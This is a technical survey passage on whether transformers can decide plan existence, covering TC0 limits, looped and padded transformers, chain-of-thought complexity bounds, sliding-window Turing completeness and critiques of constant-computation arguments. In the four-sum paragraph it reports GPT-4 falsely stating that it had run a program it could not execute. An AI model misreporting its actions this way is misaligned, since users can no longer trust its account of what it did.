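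Nobody has proved that planning lies outside non-uniform TC0. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), Fortnow notes that complexity theorists cannot even show this for NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. PSPACE lies inside NEXP, so a proof that planning has no such circuits would settle that question too. The strongest known result of this kind, according to *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025), is that NEXP lies outside ACC0, a class of circuits that can test whether the number of 1s is divisible by some fixed number but have no threshold gates.

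Recent AI results have changed this only slightly. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That refutation led to the first proof that some problem solvable in exponential time with the help of an NP solver needs more than linearly many gates, even in circuits of unrestricted depth. The bound is only about n√(log n).

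There is still good reason to doubt that planning has small non-uniform circuits. Weights chosen for a given input size are a form of information prepared before the instance arrives, and Bäckström and Jonsson showed that if polynomially many bits of such information were enough, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. So planning is very probably out of reach even for non-uniform transformers of polynomial size, but this conclusion depends on the hierarchy not collapsing.

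It is debatable whether the uniform or the non-uniform version applies when AI companies keep training larger models. Fortnow treats the learned weights as non-uniform, since they differ in each new model and come from a long optimisation. A commenter on the post replies that the whole series of models could be called uniform, because a single program, gradient descent on a network of the right size, produces every model in it. If so, the exclusion depends on the time and memory that training takes. Logarithmic memory is certainly not enough to train a language model. But if training and running a model for instances of size n both take polynomial time, a series that solved planning would give a polynomial-time algorithm for it, possibly a randomised one, and hardly anyone believes one exists.

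The prompt can also help. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d written out in its input. Someone who knew a good circuit for instances of a certain size could therefore supply it as instructions. For planning in general, someone would still have to find such a circuit, and it may not exist.

### Larger models for larger instances

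Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers only a single pass. It also concerns exact solutions, so it doesn't rule out a transformer that gets one instance in a billion wrong. And it is asymptotic, so the instances a given transformer gets wrong may all be enormous.

Some limits apply to inputs of a definite size, but mainly for very small networks. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses communication complexity, which measures how much information the parts of a computation must exchange. It proves that a single transformer layer can't compose two functions, such as looking up the parent of someone's parent, once the functions range over enough people. This result needs no conjecture, but the paper's results for harder tasks that combine many steps do. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that stronger results are hard to get because proving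 limits on transformers in which every position can read every other would also prove limits on a type of constant-depth circuit that existing techniques can't handle.

Whether building larger models for larger problems gets around an asymptotic theorem depends on what grows. Making the model wider, with longer vectors at each position, does not get it out of TC0. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves this for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial growth in width, provided that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute the weights. A series of ever wider models therefore still can't solve planning, and this result again doesn't rely on any conjecture.

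Additional layers are more useful. The same paper describes a transformer that decides whether a route connects two points in a graph. It needs 18 layers plus two for each doubling of the number of points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. The paper calls the limit at 80 layers practically unbounded, but this ignores the length of the input. For n points, the construction adds n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 10²⁸ tokens for 2.1 billion points. A context window of 256,000 tokens has room for only 63 points, though a more efficient construction might fit more.

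A planning problem can be represented as a graph, with a point for every state and an arrow for every action that turns one state into another. A plan is then a route from the initial state to a goal. With 20 facts there are 2²⁰ states, but the construction needs only 58 layers. It works like Bylander's procedure, except that it tries every midpoint for every pair of states at the same time. Each of its 20 rounds doubles the length of the routes it can find.

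But the transformer would have to read the complete map of states, which takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) tokens, and it would need another 2⁶⁰ blank tokens. A STRIPS description of the same problem might fit on a page. The obstacle for this transformer is therefore the size of the map, not the length of the plan.

The reply about larger models is therefore correct but of limited help. For any instance size, some transformer is large enough to solve every instance of that size. But if the number of layers and the width grew only polynomially with instance size, and a polynomial-time program could produce the weights, planning would be in P. Unless P = PSPACE, then, polynomial growth is not enough for models whose weights can be produced this way. A larger model may still solve more of the instances that arise in practice.

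### Depth that grows with the input

The 2025 paper is mainly about transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A looped transformer can do this without extra weights by repeating the same block of layers, adding one repetition each time the input length doubles.

This small change probably adds a lot of power. For example, TC0 circuits probably can't track a series of card shuffles, but a looped transformer can do it by combining neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. For 1,000 shuffles, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,000 steps. More generally, a block of eight layers repeated log n times, followed by nine more layers, can run any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once from left to right. The graph construction also uses repeated layers, two per round.

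The paper also tests whether training finds such solutions. Ordinary transformers, without loops, were trained on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and had to give the combined result after every step. For each model size, the paper reports the longest sequence on which the best training run was still at least 95% accurate. In the fitted curves, at width 512, this length doubles with about every 4.8 added layers, rising from about 23 steps at 6 layers to over 300 at 24. At six layers, doubling the width adds only about seven steps. The width curve rests on just four widths at one depth, but the contrast is large and agrees with the theory. However, the experiment covers only tracking a given series of moves, which is a different task from choosing them.

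Other results show exactly what padding adds. Padding consists of blank tokens, also called pause tokens, placed after the input. They carry no information, but the model computes a vector at each one, which allows more parallel computation. Without padding, attention compares at most n² pairs of positions for an input of length n, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates. London and Kanade simulate a circuit using one pause token for each gate and each wire. One transformer layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the next combines the wires' values at each gate, so two transformer layers reproduce one level of the circuit.

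London and Kanade prove that with polynomially many pause tokens, log-precision transformers can decide every problem in TC0, and constant-precision ones every problem in AC0. They also prove that constant-precision transformers without pause tokens can decide only some of these AC0 problems, if the weights may vary freely with input size. In their experiments, two-layer transformers with pause tokens learned to tell whether a string had an odd number of 1s, which those without pause tokens apparently could not learn.

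*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a padded transformer whose block is looped about logᵈ n times, meaning (log n)ᵈ, decides exactly the problems in TCᵈ. This class is TC0 with the constant depth replaced by a multiple of logᵈ n. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show that with constant precision, the corresponding class is exactly ACᵈ. They also find that once a padded transformer has log precision, adding precision or width, or switching between soft and averaging hard attention, does not change its class.

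| Transformer | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| Fixed depth, constant precision, padding | Exactly AC0 |
| Fixed depth, log precision, no padding | Only problems in TC0 |
| Fixed depth, log precision, padding | Exactly TC0 |
| Depth growing with log n, log precision, no padding | Every finite-automaton problem; only problems in TC1 |
| About logᵈ n loops, constant precision, padding | Exactly ACᵈ |
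| About logᵈ n loops, log precision, padding | Exactly TCᵈ |

The union of the classes TCᵈ over all fixed d is NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by some power of log n. NC contains L and NL and lies inside P, but no one has proved whether NC equals P. If it doesn't, even these transformers can't solve P-complete problems such as Horn-clause satisfiability.

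These theorems are about which weights exist, and training may not find those weights. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, describes a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and 24 separate layers trained on the same amount of text. The looped model, which had half as many layers to store, scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text. It ran two loops for every input, rather than a number that grows with the input, so the comparison tests whether reusing layers is worthwhile and not whether trained models gain the powers in the table.

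Letting depth grow this way doesn't change the worst-case result for planning. The three-step argument still works, with a little more memory in step 1. Evaluating a circuit of depth logᵈ n can require storing logᵈ n partly evaluated gates at once, each taking a constant multiple of log n bits, so it needs about logᵈ⁺¹ n bits. With d = 2 and an input of a million symbols, that is roughly 8,000 bits, up to a constant factor. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems in PSPACE need more memory than any fixed power of log n. So no padded, looped transformer in the table can decide plan existence on every instance, whether or not NC equals P.

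## Proofs about what chain of thought adds

Chain of thought removes the fixed limit on sequential steps that keeps a single forward pass from deciding whether a plan exists. The number of tokens the model may write then acts like running time, and the length of its context window acts like memory. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can decide exactly the problems in P, which probably don't include general planning. If the context window is polynomial and the number of tokens is unlimited, they can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, including general planning.

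### One token per step of a Turing machine

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step the machine takes. The token records what changed in that step: the internal state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. Take the machine from the translation into planning, which accepts a row of 1s if there is an even number of them. For two 1s, the chain of thought has three tokens:

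1. Entered "odd", wrote a blank, moved right.
2. Entered "even", wrote a blank, moved right.
3. Entered "accept", wrote a blank, stayed put.

No token contains the tape itself. Before each step, the model has to work out which symbol is now under the head, and it does so within a single pass:

1. It finds the head. The head's position is the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves to the left. Attention computes averages and not sums, so at token i the model gets this position divided by i.
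2. It finds the last visit. It compares the current head position with the head position at every earlier token and picks the latest match.
3. It reads the symbol that the matching token recorded. If nothing matches, the cell still holds its original content.

The small network that follows attention then applies the machine's rules and produces the next token.

The comparison in step 2 is the difficult part, because the averages have different denominators. A head at cell 3 shows up as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/25 at the twenty-fifth. Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector to a fixed length. For a head at cell x, the model forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i). Rescaling it to length 1 cancels the i and leaves (x, 1, −x, −1) divided by √(2x² + 2), which depends only on the cell. The model scores two cells q and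 k by the inner product of their vectors:

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

The score is 1 if q = k and smaller otherwise. For example, cell 3 scores 1 against itself and about 0.997 against cell 4. If the head has visited a cell several times, several earlier tokens score 1, so the model adds a small bonus that favours later tokens. The bonus must be small enough that a different cell never outscores a match. Merrill and Sabharwal show that at token i a different cell scores at least 1/(2i⁴) below a match, and they keep the bonus smaller than that.

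The construction assumes that attention averages equally over the best-scoring positions, that each position can read only earlier tokens and not its own, and that layer normalisation is slightly more general than in real models. It also assumes that the bits used to store each number grow with the logarithm of the text's total length, including the chain of thought.

### How many tokens planning takes

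Let CoT(t) be the class of problems that some transformer decides after writing t intermediate tokens, where t may depend on the input length n. TIME(t) and SPACE(t) are the problems that a Turing machine solves with time or memory proportional to t. The simulation puts TIME(t) inside CoT(t), and Merrill and Sabharwal also prove two limits in the other direction:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

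CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

The memory limit holds because a Turing machine can run the transformer by storing the tokens written so far and reusing the same logarithmic memory to compute each new one. Logarithmic memory is enough for any single pass. The time limit holds because each of the n + t positions attends to at most n + t others, and attending to each one involves only short numbers. Both limits hold for any weights and don't depend on the special assumptions behind the simulation.

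If the number of tokens is proportional to log n, the memory limit puts CoT(t) inside L. The space hierarchy theorem then rules out planning without relying on a conjecture, just as it does for a single pass. Such short chains may add nothing. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a result that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in real models, stay within TC0 when they write logarithmically many tokens. This is because, with v possible tokens and c × log n steps, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one the transformer would write.

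The memory limit also shows that much longer chains are insufficient. The translation in the hardness proof turns a Turing machine with m cells into a planning instance of roughly m × log m symbols, because each cell needs its own facts and each fact needs a name. If a transformer could decide these instances with a chain that grew more slowly than m, every problem solvable with m cells would be solvable with substantially less memory, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem. So for planning instances of length n, the chain has to grow at least as fast as n / log n. For a million symbols, that is about 50,000 tokens, up to a constant factor. This bound also doesn't depend on any conjecture.

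Merrill and Sabharwal find a clear gain when the chain of thought grows linearly with the input. With one token per input symbol, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, so it can track 1,000 card shuffles by writing the order of the cards after each shuffle. TC0 circuits probably cannot track arbitrarily long series of shuffles. If the number of tokens grows with the square of the input length, a transformer can decide whether a route joins two points in a network of one-way streets.

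With polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, because a chain of that length can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm and a Turing machine can simulate any such chain in polynomial time. A transformer of this kind can therefore run any polynomial-time method for an easy kind of planning, such as Blocksworld, but it can decide whether a plan exists in general only if P = PSPACE.

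Almost no one expects P = PSPACE, so general planning is almost certainly out of reach for transformers with chains of thought of polynomial length, as it is for conventional polynomial-time programs. Once a model can write a polynomial number of tokens, the complexity argument is no longer specific to transformers.

### Shorter chains and parallel chains

A Turing machine needs at least n steps to read an input of length n, whereas a transformer reads the whole input in parallel. The simulation may therefore use more tokens than necessary, and some problems might be solvable with far shorter chains of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several simple problems cannot be, at least by transformers in which each attention head reads from only one position.

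Their main example is parity, deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even. The obvious chain writes the running parity after each bit, which takes one token per bit, and they prove that no chain can do better by more than a constant factor. In outline:

1. By fixing a small fraction of the input bits, one can mislead the attention heads so that whatever the transformer computes at any position depends on only a few of the remaining bits.
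2. Each token in the chain then also depends on only a few bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing those bits as well settles the whole chain and the answer, and most of the input is still free.
3. For parity this is impossible, because changing any free bit changes the answer.

The bound requires no conjecture about complexity classes. Amiri and colleagues show that, for any finite automaton, either the problem lies in AC0 and needs no chain, or the chain must grow at least linearly. They also prove roughly linear lower bounds for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a route joins two points in a graph. Planning includes problems of this kind. The planning instances built from the even-counting machine have a plan exactly when the number of 1s is even, and finding a plan on a complete map of states means finding a route through a graph.

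These bounds do not automatically apply to real attention, which can average over many positions. TC0 circuits can compute parity, and so can some idealised transformers without any chain, but long chains still seem to help in practice. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that gave only every k-th running parity. The models succeeded up to a k of about 3 and failed at larger values, which make the chain shorter.

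Instead of writing one long chain, a model can write many short ones in parallel and take a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on graphs with two disconnected parts, where the model must identify which of two target points is in the same part as the starting point. One chain of polynomial length solves the problem. If each chain has only a constant number of tokens, a vote over polynomially many chains is barely more accurate than a coin flip on the hardest inputs, assuming that TC0 does not contain all of L. This follows because TC0 circuits, which have constant depth, can simulate all the short chains in parallel and count the votes.

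The proof that short parallel chains fail on plan existence needs no such assumption. A machine with logarithmic memory could go through every possible chain of constant length, calculate how likely the model is to write it, and so work out which answer is most likely to win the vote. If that answer were always right, plan existence would be in L, which is known to be false.

To study chains of more than constant length, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simpler model in which each step of a chain looks up the neighbours of one point. On a graph made of two disjoint paths of length ℓ, a chain that looks up ℓ − 1 points always finds the answer. A chain that looks up fewer than about half that many is right with probability exactly one half, so voting among any number of these chains doesn't help.

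Mirtaheri and colleagues also construct graphs in which a chain passes d junctions, each offering a short path and one twice as long that looks the same at first. A chain slightly more than twice as long as the shortest route almost always succeeds. But for chains noticeably shorter than one and a half times that route, the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with d. A chain with just enough steps for the shortest route has to guess right at every junction, so with 20 junctions it reaches the end about once in a million attempts. This part of the argument assumes that transformers are no better than the simplified model, and they give only informal reasons for that assumption. They did find the predicted pattern in experiments with a small transformer and a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where many extra chains were needed to make up for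 a small cut in chain length.

### A context window as long as the memory

The simulation with one token per step needs a window that covers the entire chain, because the model may have to read any earlier token to find out what a cell contains. An instance with 20 facts can have a plan of over a million actions, so even at one token per action the chain would overflow a window of 256,000 tokens. A Turing machine doing the same computation needs only a few cells for the current state.

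Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, show that the window doesn't have to be longer than the memory. They let WINDOW[s] be the problems that a transformer of constant size decides when each new token depends only on the last s tokens, up to a constant factor, and the chain may be as long as necessary. For any s that is at least the input length, they prove

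WINDOW[s] = SPACE[s]

One half of the proof shows that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer. The machine stores the current window, computes the next token, adds it and deletes the oldest one, so it never needs memory for more than s tokens and its intermediate calculations.

For the other half, they use a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue instead of on a tape. At each step it removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. A context window already works this way, since each new token pushes the oldest one out. Li and Wang store the Turing machine's tape in the window as a loop:

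- Each token holds the symbol from one cell and the machine's internal state at the time the model wrote the token.
- The oldest token in the window holds the cell under the head. The newest holds the current internal state.
- The model reads these two tokens, applies the machine's rule and writes a token with the updated symbol and state. The oldest token drops out, so the next cell is now at the front.

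A move to the right happens automatically. For a move to the left, the required cell has just gone to the back of the queue, so the model copies tokens unchanged until that cell reaches the front again. With 1,000 cells, one move to the left takes about 1,000 tokens. In general, a computation with t steps and s cells takes at most a constant multiple of t × s tokens.

The transformer that does this has only one layer and one attention head, and its weights and precision stay the same for every input length. Only the positional encoding changes, by an explicit formula, so that the model can identify the oldest token in a longer window. Each pass does very little computation, so the model solves hard problems by running many passes.

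Because plan existence is in PSPACE, this theorem implies that one fixed transformer with a window of polynomial length can correctly decide whether a plan exists for every STRIPS instance, with no unproved assumption. Bylander's midpoint procedure, for example, stores about n² bits for n facts. At one bit per token, a window of 256,000 tokens would hold the midpoints for roughly 500 facts, not counting the actions and the bookkeeping. The theorem sets no limit on running time, which would be impractically long.

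Li and Wang point out that the transformer could find plans without containing a planning algorithm, by running Levin's universal search. This search tries all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time and checks their outputs. For problems with checkable solutions, such as finding a plan, it is as fast as the fastest algorithm up to a constant factor. That constant grows exponentially with the length of the program the search has to find, so this too is a result about what is possible in principle.

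A window of fixed length limits how long a useful chain can be. With v possible tokens, a window of s tokens has at most vˢ different contents. If the model always picks its most likely token, it will repeat itself forever once the same contents come up twice. So every chain that ends has at most about vˢ tokens, which is exponential in the window length.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens needed to go round the queue. Its transformer keeps several queues, each much longer than the one before. The cells near the head are in the shortest queue, where a full turn takes little time, and the model rarely has to move symbols to or from the longer ones. Each simulated step then takes about sᶜ tokens instead of s. The exponent c is 6k/K, where k is the machine's number of tapes and K is the transformer's number of layers times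 its number of heads per layer. With two tapes and K = 120, c is 0.1, so a memory of a million cells multiplies the number of tokens by about 4 instead of a million, up to a constant factor.

### Erasing finished work

A model can also keep its window short by deleting parts of its chain of thought. In *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one special marker before it starts a subtask, a second between the working and the result, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, a fixed rule outside the model deletes the working and the markers and keeps the result. Subtasks can contain further subtasks.

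Bylander's procedure fits this pattern well. Each question about a midpoint is a subtask with a yes-or-no answer, so the rule does the erasing the procedure relies on.

Yang and colleagues prove that with this method a transformer can simulate a Turing machine that takes T steps and uses S cells by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, in a context proportional to S. The model summarises the tape only when the context is more than twice as long as the summary would be. By then it has written enough new tokens that the summaries increase the total only by a constant factor. Summarising after every step would take S tokens per step.

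They also trained small transformers to solve quantified Boolean formulas, statements of the form "for every value of x there is a value of y such that...". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, like plan existence. With ten variables, erasing cut the longest text the model had to hold from 151,661 tokens to 649. A model with 10.6 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens then answered all 100 test questions correctly. With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model did about as well as one with no chain. This comparison mostly shows the effect of the window, because the ordinary chains were far too long to fit. On satisfiability problems with ten variables, accuracy was 100% with erasing and 50% without it, which is no better than guessing.

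Erasing saves memory but not time. If P ≠ PSPACE, the total number of tokens needed for general planning still grows faster than any polynomial. Similarly, with or without erasing, no chain of polynomial length solves satisfiability unless P = NP.

### The cost in tokens

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs only one token for each state it visits. With 30 facts there are 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and visiting all of them takes about 124 days. With 40 facts it takes about 348 years. For some instances, such as the binary counter, a model that has to write out the plan can't avoid visiting every state, because the only plan goes through all of them.

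The estimate of 124 days assumes one token per state, which is also optimistic. If the model writes out all 30 facts for each state, the estimate rises to about ten years. With a single queue of 1,000 tokens, a computation that keeps moving left could take 340 years.

When there are real choices to make, using less memory takes more time. With 30 facts, an ordinary search would need a window that holds up to a billion states, while the midpoint procedure fits in a small window but takes far longer. A polynomial window is enough for every instance only because the theorem allows such long running times.

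Conventional programs run into the same problem, but with more facts. A program that handled a million states a second would get through 2³⁰ states in 18 minutes and 2⁴⁰ in 13 days, but 2⁶⁰ would take over 36,000 years. The difference in speed lets it handle about 13 more facts in the same time, since 2¹³ is close to 10,000.

The table gives the main results for inputs of length n. "Whole text" means the model can read the input and everything it has written.

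| Intermediate tokens | Window | Problems the transformers can decide | General planning? | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole text | Only problems in TC0 | No | None |
| Proportional to log n | Whole text | Only problems in L | No | None |
| Growing more slowly than n / log n | Whole text | Only problems that need correspondingly little memory | No | None |
| Proportional to n | Whole text | All linear-time problems; only problems solvable in roughly quadratic time | No | P ≠ PSPACE |
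| Polynomial in n | Whole text | Exactly P | No | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Polynomial in n | Exactly PSPACE | Yes | None |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Every problem that any algorithm can decide | Yes | None |

### Training, rounding and errors

The "No" entries hold for all possible weights, so they apply to any trained model that meets the theorem's assumptions, whereas the "Yes" entries mean only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say their simulation doesn't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. Whether training finds suitable weights for planning has to be tested experimentally.

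Some theory suggests that chains of thought make learning easier. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with intermediate steps than without them. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a restricted family of transformers, designed to capture those that can generalise to longer inputs, can simulate any Turing machine. These transformers use softmax attention, as real models do, instead of the idealised attention in most such proofs. However, Brösamle and Eckstein note in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that this simulation is exponentially slower than the machine it simulates.

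Rounding is a practical problem for the simulation with one token per step. The match scores of tape cells 99 and 100 differ by about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding to 32 bits would make the two cells indistinguishable. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the same would happen with cells 4 and 5.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid such tiny differences. The numbers that pass between layers are all −1, 0 or 1, and the model writes positions in binary. To find the last visit to a cell, it runs a binary search through the earlier tokens, using one layer for each binary digit. An extra network after each attention layer moves any value that is off by at most a quarter back to −1, 0 or 1, so rounding errors can't build up. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The number of parameters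 has to grow in proportion to the cube of the logarithm of the running time, so going from a million steps to a billion multiplies it by about 3.4. If the model regularly replaces its chain with a summary of the current state, its size depends on the memory used and not on the running time.

They tested this on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a standard search that fills in cells and backtracks after a contradiction. A six-layer model did badly with ordinary chains of thought of up to 16,384 tokens. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, while adding two layers fixed the poor performance, as their theory suggests. Six layers were enough with summaries after about every 512 tokens.

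A larger model that used summaries learned from Sudokus that took at most 4,096 tokens. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took one to nine million tokens each. Brösamle and Eckstein say this worked because hard Sudokus take longer than easy ones but need no more memory. Planning instances with more facts have larger states, so the result may not carry over to them.

The Sudoku result also gives an idea of how reliable each token has to be. All the simulations assume that the model never writes a wrong token. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the run, then solving 92 of 100 puzzles with at least a million tokens each takes an error rate below about one in ten million. At one error in ten million tokens, a chain of 2³⁰ tokens would still contain more than a hundred errors. A model that noticed and corrected its mistakes might still reach the goal, but none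 of these constructions includes a step for doing so.

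## Arguments from constant computation per token

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. Many public arguments that language models cannot plan start from this observation rather than from circuits or complete problems. The reasoning is that hard problems take more computation than easy ones, so a model that never does more must be guessing. That conclusion doesn't follow if the model can write thousands of tokens before it answers.

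### Easy and hard blanks

One version, which circulated online when GPT-4 was new, compares two sentences that end in a blank. The first is "The richest country in North America is the United States of ...". In the second, the blank is the result of applying SHA-1, a function that scrambles text into a fixed-length code, 500 times to the string "abc123". The model does the same amount of computation for both. According to the argument, it therefore can't fill in the second blank, because otherwise it could solve every problem in constant time.

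That last step is wrong because complexity theory is about families of problems that grow without limit, and the second blank has one fixed answer, which a table with a single entry supplies instantly. The example still illustrates sequential depth well. SHA-1 has 80 rounds, so applying it 500 times takes 40,000 rounds, each of which needs the result of the one before. A large model has only around a hundred layers. No known theorem rules out a shortcut, but a model that hasn't memorised the answer would probably need one.

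The argument can also be made by counting operations. To write n tokens, a model looks back over up to n tokens each time, which takes about n² operations, so it supposedly can't solve problems that need more. Informal trials with GPT-4 seemed to fit this. It correctly sorted 100 random integers, which takes about n log n steps. Squaring a 3×3 matrix takes n³ steps by the usual method, and GPT-4 got every entry wrong when it answered directly but succeeded when it wrote out the working. The four-sum problem was to find four numbers in a list of 50 that added up to a target, which takes about n⁴ steps by trying every combination. GPT-4's direct answer had the right total but included a number that wasn't in the list.

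These trials don't support a limit of n². Multiplying two 3×3 matrices takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions, while even a small language model performs billions of operations per token, so GPT-4 had more than enough operations available. Four-sum can be solved in fewer than n⁴ steps by listing the sums of all 1,225 pairs, sorting them and looking for two that add up to the target.

In another attempt at four-sum, GPT-4 wrote a program, stated that it had run the program, and gave a correct answer. It had no way to run code, and the program produced a different solution when run. With 50 numbers between 1 and 100, roughly a thousand combinations of four add up to a typical target, so GPT-4 may have reached a correct answer by luck.

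One immediate reply was that a model can write out its reasoning, as GPT-4 did with the matrix, and so solve problems that no constant amount of computation could solve. The counterargument was that this is hugely inefficient, since GPT-4 used tens of trillions of operations to do those 45 sums and products. That is a fair point about efficiency, but anyone who makes it has given up the claim that the model can't solve such problems.

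The other reply was that a larger model can do more in one pass, so for any fixed matrix size, some model is large enough. Defenders of the argument answered that the model then has to grow as fast as the problem. They proposed asking instead how large a problem any affordable model could solve. That is a better question, but answering it requires actual numbers.

Someone also argued that training could never teach a network SHA-1, because a nearly correct version gives completely wrong output, which leaves no partial progress to reward. That may well be right, but the argument concerns learning and doesn't depend on how much computation each token gets.

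### Kambhampati on principled reasoning

The best-known academic version of the argument comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI planning specialist at Arizona State University. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a model that spends the same amount of time on every token cannot be doing "principled reasoning" on its own.

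Their example, in a footnote, is the yes-or-no question of whether a given theorem follows from given axioms in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually confirm every "yes", but when the answer is "no" it may search forever. They ask whether a language model will take longer to answer such a question.

A transformer does a bounded amount of computation per token, so if it must answer an instance of an undecidable problem with a single word, yes or no, the answer can't be the result of an open-ended search. But no program that always stops can answer every instance correctly, so a conventional theorem prover with a time limit has the same problem. The prover's advantage is that it can report that it ran out of time, while a model forced to choose between yes and no has to guess.

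The sentence about principled reasoning also claims more than the example supports. A processor takes roughly constant time per instruction and a Turing machine takes constant time per step, yet both can carry out principled procedures. Constant time per token rules out long computations only if the model has few tokens.

The footnote's answer to the reply about chain of thought is that step-by-step prompts or training data change "the nature of the original prompt/training". This is partly convincing for prompts, because a person who writes out the right procedure as an example deserves some of the credit. In his talk slides, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) says that the more specific the advice, the more work the human does and the less reasoning is left for the model.

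The answer is much weaker when applied to training. Every transformer takes about constant time per token, whatever its training data, so if some kind of training produces a transformer that reasons, constant time per token does not prevent reasoning. Excluding such models narrows the claim from one about what transformers can compute to one about the transformers people had trained by early 2024.

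Kambhampati separately argued that language models do "approximate retrieval". *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) uses this term to mean that they reconstruct likely text word by word from patterns in their training data, whereas principled reasoning often involves a computationally hard search. Kambhampati concludes in the slides that a task's complexity does not affect a model's guesses. A model guesses as quickly about undecidable questions as about trivial ones, without guarantees in either case, and telling it to "pause" does not change this.

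In the essay, Kambhampati uses the same idea against the claim that models can catch their own mistakes. Solutions to many hard problems are easy to check, but he argues that this helps only a system that solves problems, not one that retrieves plausible text both when it answers and when it checks.

The two arguments don't fit together well. If a problem's complexity doesn't affect whether a model solves it, complexity theory can't explain the model's failures. The essay's main evidence is that GPT-4 did far worse on planning problems after the researchers disguised the names of objects and actions. Renaming doesn't change a problem's complexity, so the result supports the idea that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, but not the argument from constant time.

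### Whether reasoning models adapt their effort

Kambhampati's position changed when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a long hidden chain of thought before answering. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) call o1 an "approximate reasoner" and fundamentally different from earlier models. They note that the time an older model took depended only on the length of its output, while o1's time and cost varied with the problem. The early version, o1-preview, used more hidden tokens on problems with longer plans until the number levelled off. They suspected that OpenAI had capped it.

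They took back part of this the following year. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) separate two kinds of system. Some generate many candidate answers and select among them. These can use an arbitrarily large amount of computation per question, in the best case proportional to the complexity of the problem. Others, such as DeepSeek's R1, are ordinary language models with extra training on intermediate tokens. They deny that these models do any problem-dependent "adaptive computation", because R1 produces each token in the usual way and even the first ChatGPT wrote longer replies to some questions than to others.

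R1's constant computation per token is a good reason not to call it a new kind of machine, but it doesn't show that R1 can't adapt. A program that repeats a loop does the same thing on every round and adapts by varying the number of rounds. R1 could likewise adapt by generating more tokens for harder problems, and experiments can test whether it does.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) found little connection between the difficulty of a problem and the length of a model's working. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of the steps that the search algorithm A* took to solve it. The number of steps measures exactly how hard a maze is for A*. The model solved 80% of new mazes of the same type, and the length of its working roughly matched that of A*. On other types of maze, the match was loose or absent. On grids with no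 walls, which need almost no search, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes kept writing until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning reflects how unfamiliar a problem is, not how hard it is. That seems right for their model, but it had learned to copy one algorithm on one type of maze, so the result may not carry over to large models with much broader training.

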